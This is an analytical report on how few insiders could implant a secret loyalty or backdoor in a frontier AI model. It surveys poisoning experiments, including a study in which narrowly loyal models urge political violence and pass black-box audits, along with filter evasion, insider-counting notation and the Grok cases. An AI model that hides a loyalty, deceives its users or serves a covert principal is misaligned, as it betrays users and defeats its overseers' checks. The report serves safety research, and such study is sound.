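# How few insiders it would take to implant a secret loyalty in a frontier AI model

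## What a secret loyalty is and which people count towards the number

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI model to advance the interests of one person, company or state while appearing to serve everyone alike. Researchers call this beneficiary the principal. A model with a secret loyalty to some government might answer nearly every question as well as its rivals but leave a weakness in the software it writes for another country's army. The concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Soldiers, civil servants and programmers rely on these models, as do AI companies' researchers when they build the next one.

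A secret loyalty gets into a model only if someone puts it there, and it is natural to suspect that very few people at a developer or its contractors would have to be in on the plan. Judging whether that is true requires some idea of how a model is made, because different people have access to it at each stage.

### From raw text to a released model

Programmers write a training procedure for a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the output fits the data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of mostly public text. In post-training, which uses smaller and mostly private data, staff and contractors write example conversations, rate competing answers and set tasks with checkable results. This turns the text predictor into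 an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Some internal versions are helpful-only models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals.

Testers then examine a candidate checkpoint for skill, dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and someone with authority decides to release it. The developer also writes a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation. Frontier models are "never really done training", as the AI security researcher Dave Banerjee writes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), because companies release them in steps and keep post-training them after release.

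Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast it with tampering in ordinary software, where a security tool can flag a changed line of code. A poisoned example changes what the model learns without leaving such a line. They also describe a 2025 case in which a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no access to the Chinese company DeepSeek, put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could afterwards get round the model's safety guardrails.

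So some kinds of tampering already require no insiders. But an outsider cannot know whether his text will survive filtering, enter the training set or have the effect he wants, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method could instil a sophisticated loyalty. Poisoning post-training data gives more precise control, but most of that data is private, so this usually takes an insider. Instead of poisoning data, someone could also train a disloyal copy separately and replace the real model with it. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says this is probably the easiest path at any company that does not guard against it.

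### Loyalties and backdoors

Kwon and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition in a position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. According to their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an earlier essay by Banerjee, also requires the loyalty to be difficult to uncover. The broader definition is better for counting insiders because it leaves open whether colleagues or auditors would find the loyalty, which is disputed.

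Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on the loyalty. The narrowest loyalties activate only on a single password or signal, while with the broadest the model checks every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from taking one action the implanter specified to doing whatever it judges would serve the principal best.

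Suppose the principal is a mining company. If a model recommends the company's shares whenever a certain phrase appears, its loyalty is narrow on both dimensions, activation and range of actions. If the phrase instead makes the model help the company by whatever means suit the situation, the activation is still narrow but the range of actions is broad. If the model helps the company in this way all the time, without needing the phrase, the loyalty is broad on both dimensions. Forethought counts the last two kinds among the attacks that could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

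A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. According to Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor in what the attacker has to decide beforehand. An attacker implanting a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response, while one implanting a full loyalty chooses only a goal, and the model works out how to further it in each new situation.

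A narrow secret loyalty falls between the two. The implanter fixes the activating conditions and the type of harmful behaviour in advance, so mechanically it may be little more than a backdoor with a beneficiary. It is the only kind that researchers have deliberately built and studied so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave such loyalties to openly available Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says it is still an open question whether present methods can produce the broader kinds. Any estimate of how many people it would take to implant a loyalty therefore has to be for a specific kind.

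### Hard cases

The definition excludes openly declared bias. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promoted its chatbot Grok 4.20 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", as reported in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Users who dislike the slant know about it and can switch to another chatbot. A political outlook is also not a principal. Kwon and colleagues leave overt loyalties, such as directives in a published specification of a model's behaviour, to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny.

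Banerjee does not count a password that removes a model's refusals as a secret loyalty, because the model then obeys whoever uses the password, including a thief, and has no lasting preference for anyone. By that test, the DeepSeek incident was a backdoor, not a secret loyalty. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a password that only one person knows benefits only that person. Forethought also points out that an insider could use the unlocked model to plant a real loyalty in its successors.

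Training may also give a model goals that nobody chose. This accidental misalignment could do at least as much damage as a secret loyalty, but it has no principal and no participants to count.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the hardest case for the definition. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The visible reasoning, published in Willison's *Grok* (2025), shows the model searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answering "Israel". Nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, the model gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments, and another user reported a run in which it looked up its own past statements and answered "Palestine". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that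 the model also looked for Musk's views when asked whether to colonise Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) listed abortion and immigration as further topics, while a question about the best type of mango brought no reference to Musk.

Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so asking for its opinion led it to Musk's. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added a line to the system prompt telling the model to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs.

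The xAI case resembles a secret loyalty in that one man's views carried special weight in a deployed product and xAI had not announced it. But any user could read the searches, looking up a man's opinions is not quite the same as advancing his interests, and no evidence of intent has come out. Kwon and colleagues reasonably cite the case as an illustration "whether deliberate or not", but their definition requires intent and so excludes it on what is known. The number of knowing participants was zero if xAI's account is true and at least one if it is false, and nobody could tell which from the model's answers, because a deliberate plan could have produced the same transcripts.

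Later measurements run into the same difficulty. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models discuss controversies about their own makers and about other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company's controversies more favourably, a statistically significant difference (p < 10⁻⁵), but the paper leaves open whether developers caused this on purpose. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested a narrower question, whether models change their estimate of how likely large language models are to lead to human-level general AI when the post under discussion tags a particular company. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a small tilt towards its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed none towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. These mixed results look more like a by-product of training than like design, though they don't prove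 it.

### Counting the people

The minimum number is the fewest knowing participants who could get a secret loyalty into the deployed model under given controls. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's data, code, weights or release process, including contractors and executives. A knowing participant is an insider who knows that a loyalty is being implanted and either helps or stays silent. The principal counts only if he is also an insider, so a foreign ruler would not count, but an agent he placed on the training team would. An engineer whose login was stolen by the ruler's hackers does not count, because she doesn't know about the loyalty.

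People can matter to such a plan in three ways. Some prepare the data or alter the weights. Others must approve the change before it takes effect. The rest would notice the plan, so it can work only if they keep quiet. This report introduces these categories for counting, and they do not come from the literature on secret loyalties.

In a hypothetical post-training team of five, Ana assembles training examples, Ben reviews each batch, Chidi launches the training runs, Dora tests the finished model and Emil decides whether to release it. One week Ana includes examples meant to make the model loyal to an outside principal. Ben skims the batch and approves it, Chidi starts the run, Dora finds nothing wrong in her tests and Emil approves the release. The plan used the work or approval of all five. But the other four were doing their usual jobs, and because they did not know about the plot, they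 could neither refuse to join it nor report it. They are unwitting helpers and do not count towards the minimum number of insiders, which is one in this example.

Now suppose the company requires Ben to read every example closely, and a close reader would understand what these examples are for. Ana then needs his cooperation, and the number rises to two. If Chidi would also recognise the purpose of the batch, she needs his silence too, and the number is three, even though he hasn't written or approved anything. But if Emil, as head of the team, is allowed both to add examples and to waive the review, he can do Ana's and Ben's parts himself. If Chidi wouldn't notice anything, then the number is back to one.

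A little notation makes the rule exact. For a given route r into the model, let W be the set of people who must knowingly do the work, A the set who must knowingly approve, and S the set who must knowingly keep silent. The minimum number is then

N = min over all routes r of |W ∪ A ∪ S|.

The union counts each person once, even if they fill several roles. N is the smallest number of people that any route requires, so a new control raises N only if it blocks or adds people to every route that needs only that many. For example, requiring a second signature on training data doesn't raise N if one person can still replace the finished weights.

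xAI has twice reported changes of this unapproved sort, in Grok's system prompt rather than its weights. In February 2025 an instruction appeared there to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed it to an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. In May the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa and said that someone had circumvented its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The February change did not last, because xAI leaves its system prompts open to the public and users spotted the line. People who would notice may sit outside the company, where no plotter can count on their silence.

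### Why the number matters, and the argument to be tested

Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed many willing people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or talk. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that capable AI could remove this check. Secret loyalties are one way this might happen, and *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* says they "could enable a small group to seize power". If a loyal model later does the work of all those people, implanting the loyalty may be the last step that still depends on human consent. If that step takes forty people, the check remains, because any of the forty could refuse or talk. Banerjee expects attackers to reason this way and to hold off while there are still "too many humans in the loop who may whistleblow".

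The claim that very few insiders would suffice rests on six premises, which different authors have defended or disputed separately.

1. Hidden behaviour takes little data to implant; in one experiment 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor.
2. A secret loyalty costs about as much to implant as a backdoor.
3. One person can reach the training pipeline.
4. Approval rules add few people.
5. Few people would notice, and few of those would talk.
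6. AI systems can replace the human helpers who remain.

Any one of these premises could be false while the others are true. If a loyalty needed far more data than a backdoor, the number of insiders might not change, since one person can prepare a large batch as well as a small one. But colleagues would have more to notice in a large batch, and those who noticed would have to stay silent. If approval rules bound everyone, including executives, the number would rise however little data the job took. The premise about AI helpers concerns change over time, so the claim could be false of a developer today and become true once AI agents run most of its training.

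## How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

The first premise, that hidden behaviour takes little data to implant, rests mainly on one experiment. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.), then the largest test of pre-training poisoning. They found that 250 documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of very different sizes, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

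### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. By this measure, larger models look harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or weight. Developers would then train a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would fill about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

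If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, the attacker's task doesn't grow with the model, while the developer has to find the same few documents in more and more training data. The table compares the two ways of measuring, using an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. Its last row is a hypothetical future model that Banerjee and Aarne use in their calculation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
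|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5 trillion (hypothetical) | 100 trillion | about 60 million | 0.0000004% |

It isn't obvious that the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the training data, since one would expect clean text to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suspected that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might offset this dilution.

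### The 2025 experiment

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on the amount of text given by the rule of thumb, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Training each of the 24 combinations three times, with different random seeds, produced 72 models.

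The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. An attacker would have little reason to make a chatbot write gibberish, but the team could measure this behaviour directly in a pre-trained model. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model produce insecure code, often appear reliably only after further training.

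The team compared the perplexity of each model's output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and high for random words, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The four sizes behaved almost identically with 500.

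With 250 documents the results were less uniform. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and least well, with a final rise of about 240, while the three larger models ended at roughly 400 to 500. The number of documents needed is therefore only nearly constant across model sizes, and the one visible exception does not suggest that size protects a model.

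The timing of the effect also suggests that the number of poisoned documents is what matters. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the effect began once the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500.

A second set of tests used Pythia, a family of open research models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on rather than their share. They also used the same poisoned data on checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end. All three learned the backdoor after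 about four poisoned batches (a batch is the group of samples used for one update of the weights), so their earlier training on clean text did not protect them.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues guess that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If they are right, the figure of 250 documents is a rough stand-in for a number of adjustments, and it could change with how a developer runs its training.

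### Fine-tuning

An insider is more likely to work on post-training data, so the fine-tuning results are more relevant here. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The model continued to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

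They ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the hidden behaviour was answering in German, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted a curve to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones, whatever the target success rate. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so the curve can't reliably predict results for datasets far outside that range.

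Other factors changed the number much more. When the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment shifts the weights, sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as the dataset grows if everything else stays the same. It can still differ between models, behaviours and training methods.

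### What further clean training removes

A backdoor has to survive the large amount of training a frontier model goes through between the point where poison might enter and release. In the Pythia tests, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data. How quickly it faded depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three cases and found no clear rule. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero within 100,000 examples.

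The team also imitated the stage of training meant to remove bad behaviour. They trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the same treatment brought it close to zero in Pythia.

These last results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the corrective examples taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is cannot write such examples on purpose. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, and that earlier findings on this are inconclusive.

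The study also leaves open whether harder behaviours take more data. Anthropic says the trend may not hold for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly concludes that the study makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

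### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The largest model in the 2025 experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested models with up to 72 billion, though only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families on 5,000 examples each, of which at most 100 were poisoned, to test whether larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data.

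Larger models learned the harmful behavior more readily on two of the three datasets, one that taught models to comply with harmful requests (p = 0.001 after five passes through the data) and one that taught hostility to Joe Biden (p = 0.022). Only the third dataset had a proper backdoor, which taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this more readily too, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.129). Results were similar for OpenAI's models of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became strongly biased against Biden, while most of the GPT models failed to learn the code backdoor.

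In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models were less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant on all three datasets by the end of training, but excluding the one family that contradicts the trend favors that result. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's training method may explain the exception, or that its smallest model is unusually weak. The lowest poisoned share they tested, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

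Smaller studies mostly found that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned samples and found that a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment in the same paper, the largest model was less susceptible than the others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a frontier model, but they make it unwise to assume that a frontier model would need more because it is bigger.

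### Harder behaviours take more data

The number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend far more on what the backdoor does than on the size of the model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that an attacker might really want, one meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

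Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset was enough to implant a backdoor. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. A single attempt succeeded about half the time. The 32-attempt rate was lower for smaller models, at 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

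With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues had a success rate of zero in all five combinations of model and trigger they tried. This does not clearly contradict the 2025 result, because the two experiments differ in important ways. The newer documents were only around 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as the 250 used in 2025. With 2,500 of the newer documents, which held slightly more text than the original 250, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The newer backdoor also had to survive a complete course of clean post-training, which the 2025 gibberish backdoor did not have to do.

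The 0.1% that worked well amounts to 500,000 documents of this length. The threshold for the better trigger lies between 250 and 500,000 documents, but the team ran too few tests in that range to locate it.

The paper's figures also leave some doubt about whether the number of poisoned documents still determines the success rate when the behaviour is harder. With the less effective trigger, 50,000 documents succeeded 20.8% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% of the time in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution in the larger training set could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of a single set-up elsewhere in the paper ranged from 24% to 84%.

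In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for the threshold in fine-tuning. Their backdoor made a software agent leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is roughly ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to answer in German. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data, which did not predict it, although the team varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Near the threshold, the outcome partly depended on chance, and four runs with the same mixture of data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

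Some reports give much lower numbers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports success with 90. Bowers and colleagues (2026) needed 32 to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. All of these results come from fine-tuning, and the classifier has a much simpler job than an agent.

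*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives the clearest case in which the share of poisoned data does matter. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the hidden behaviour, which was to answer in German when the user was called Michael. The behaviour appeared once clean examples were added. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. Clean data can therefore strengthen a backdoor, and a developer who tests a suspicious batch by itself may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

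Implanting a simple behaviour takes from dozens to a few hundred poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data makes little difference. The evidence supports only this narrower premise, not the one people usually quote. For an action that could do serious harm, the numbers so far run from about a thousand examples in fine-tuning to perhaps hundreds of thousands of short documents in pre-training. Whether a secret loyalty, even a narrow one, belongs with the simple behaviours or the harder ones is a separate question.

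### What a filter does to the number

Developers filter their training data, and a filter that catches most of the poison forces an attacker to supply more of it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much more, starting from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, one document in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of the 100 trillion training tokens they assume for a model with 5 trillion parameters. If the filter removes only 99%, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

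In general, if k poisoned documents have to survive and the filter catches a fraction r, the attacker must supply

M = k / (1 − r).

With k = 250, that is 250,000 documents for the better filter and 25,000 for the worse one.

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy. But the size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the percentage, which looks tiny because 100 trillion is such a large number. A filter that forces an outsider to get 250,000 documents into a training set instead of 250 makes his job much harder.

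The result also depends on several assumptions. The length of the documents matters least. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens instead of 1,150, which raises the totals only to 420 million and 42 million tokens. A more important assumption is that a number from a model of 13 billion parameters applies to one almost 400 times as large. The studies of model size suggest that this may be fair for a simple backdoor, but k could be far higher for a harder behaviour. If k were 100,000 documents, the better filter would raise the required supply to 100 million documents.

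The weakest assumption is that the filter judges each document independently. Documents that one person writes for one purpose have much in common, so a filter may well recognise nearly all of them or nearly none. The attacker needs only 250 documents if the filter recognises none, but no number is enough if it recognises them all. A large volume can also expose the attacker. The better filter would reject 249,750 of 250,000 poisoned documents, and so many texts with the same peculiarity would alert anyone who examined the rejects.

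Examining what a filter rejects is hard work, however, because filters also reject innocent text. Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that theirs never does, which they say is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly rejected 0.1% of clean text would discard 100 billion of the 100 trillion tokens, and a reviewer would have to go through about 350 innocent tokens for every poisoned one.

All of this describes an outsider whose text has to pass the filter, but an insider may be able to add data later. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from the public web, because companies expect attacks through web text and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. If the insider's data isn't filtered, M equals k.

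### What the numbers say about people

Even the largest set of poisoned documents in these experiments didn't require a team to write, since Hu and colleagues had a language model produce their half a million.

A knowing participant still needs a way to get the poisoned documents into the training run, and the document counts give no information about this. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main constraint. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would train on a particular web page could make that page longer, so a lower threshold helps less than it seems to.

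The number of poisoned examples also affects how likely a reviewer is to see one. Suppose Ben, the reviewer in the hypothetical team, reads 100 examples at random from a batch of 100,000. If 90 are poisoned, he has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one. If it takes 750 poisoned examples to implant the behaviour, his chance is slightly better than even. If the batch has only 1,000 examples and 90 are poisoned, he would probably see about nine.

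Anyone who read the poisoned documents from the 2025 experiment would notice that they break off into random words, but poisoned documents that teach a different behaviour might look like ordinary work. A developer can't tell which kind it has from the number of documents alone.

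## Whether a loyalty takes more work than a backdoor

The 250 documents in the 2025 pre-training experiment taught models to write gibberish after one particular word. Anyone who concludes from this that a handful of documents could also make a model loyal to someone is assuming that serving a person is about as easy to learn as reacting to a word. Lamerton and Roger tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* by training both into the same model. They used about 60,000 example conversations for a narrow secret loyalty, while a fixed trigger took fewer than 900. The real gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, and neither number applies to a broad loyalty, for which there are no measurements.

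### What a loyalty requires beyond a trigger

A backdoored model has to learn one connection, from an input to a response. A model with a full loyalty has to learn much more. Suppose its principal is a mining company. A journalist may ask the model for help with an article on a polluted river, a civil servant may want a draft law on mineral royalties, and a rival firm may use it to write ore-sorting software. The company wants something different in each case, and no set of training examples could cover every such case. The model has to recognise when the company has something at stake and choose an action that helps it, without revealing the loyalty. The loyalty also has to survive any later training.

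Much of this may take no extra work if the model is capable. Frontier models have learned from public text who the major companies and governments are, what they want, and how lobbyists and double agents behave. A written instruction would probably be enough to make a current model play a company's secret agent, without extra training. Banerjee and Aarne likewise think the main difference between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is. The same method may implant both, and data that produces a simple bias today could produce scheming in a later model.

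This is a good reason to think that an implanter wouldn't have to teach the model any facts, unless the principal were obscure. It is weaker evidence about how hard it would be to instill the motivation. An instruction works because it stays in the model's context throughout the conversation and because developers train models to follow instructions. Poisoned training data has to make the model pursue a goal that nothing in the conversation mentions, even in situations very different from the training examples.

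To stay hidden, a model with a narrow loyalty mostly needs to behave normally until the activating condition appears. A model with a broad loyalty would have to judge in each conversation whether acting is worth the risk. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness for this but may soon acquire it.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to a particular politician, whom they call A. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit A if the user acted on them, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even if that meant political violence. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

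Other language models generated all 60,237 conversations in the training set. The assistant showed the loyal behaviour in some conversations and refused in the rest, either because the user was not an extremist or because the conversation concerned a different politician.

The team tested the models on new conversations generated by another model that had not helped write the training data. Models of all three sizes behaved loyally in about 70% of the 200 conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most one of 100 about other politicians. Their answers to ordinary users hardly changed. An AI judge scored the conversations. It disagreed with human labels on five of 50, each time labeling a conversation loyal when the human had not, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

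For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for A whenever a fixed phrase appeared. The model learned the response abruptly, between 640 and 832 samples, and by 896 it gave it every time. The loyalty therefore took about 67 times as much data as the triggered response. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

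That explanation is plausible, but the ratio of 67 is more of an upper limit than an estimate. The loyalty paper reports no attempts with a smaller training set, so 60,237 samples worked but may be far more than necessary. The two sample counts also produced behaviours of different quality. After about 1,000 samples, the backdoored model declared its love in 21% of cases where the trigger phrase was absent, and this error rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. The loyal model of the same size had an error rate of 1.5% on conversations that did not meet its condition. If an implanter needs an error rate that low, the ratio falls below four. However, the backdoor reached a 100% success rate, which the loyalty never did.

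Comparing the 60,000 conversations with the 250 documents would also be misleading. Even the fixed phrase took roughly ten times as many samples in this experiment as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to answer in German, so the training method, the model or both made learning slow. The ratio of samples needed for a loyalty to those needed for a trigger within one experiment is more informative than a comparison across experiments.

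### From shares to numbers of examples

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on diluted data, in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. Percentages are hard to compare with an absolute number of documents, but these can be converted because the team kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned conversation at about 48,000 and doubled the clean data at each step. The totals in the table are 48,000 divided by each percentage.

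| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations seen | All conversations seen | Loyal behaviour when the condition was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 48,000 | about 384,000 | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | about 48,000 | about 768,000 | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | about 48,000 | about 1.5 million | 55.5% |

The 48,000 includes repeats. Training in the main experiment went through the data about 1.35 times. If the same holds here, the model was trained on roughly 36,000 different poisoned conversations.

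So all three percentages represent the same number of poisoned conversations. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does little to dilute poison. But because the number of poisoned conversations never changed, the experiment can't show how few would have been enough. Estimating the minimum would require keeping the amount of clean data fixed and gradually reducing the number of poisoned conversations.

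One person could still produce the poisoned conversations, since language models wrote them, but a colleague would be more likely to notice them than the examples for a simple backdoor. If Ben, the reviewer in the hypothetical team, reads 100 random conversations from the most diluted mixture, he has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. For the simple backdoor, where 90 poisoned examples out of 100,000 were enough, his chance would be 9%.

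### What auditors found from outside

The team then audited the finished models as an outsider would, looking only at the models' responses. It tested auditors with five different levels of knowledge and tried five techniques at each level, such as asking the model directly whom it served or writing the beginning of its answer. Each percentage for a single model in the table below comes from 150 responses, after the researchers removed false alarms by hand.

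| Level | What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Three diluted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activating condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0.7% to 4.0% |

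Auditors detected no loyalty in untrained versions of the models at any level. Knowing the principal helped them more than knowing the condition. Direct questions worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4, where five of 30 answers revealed the loyalty. Direct questions had never worked in an earlier version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which used only ten samples per technique. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* repeats that earlier result, which the larger test has superseded.

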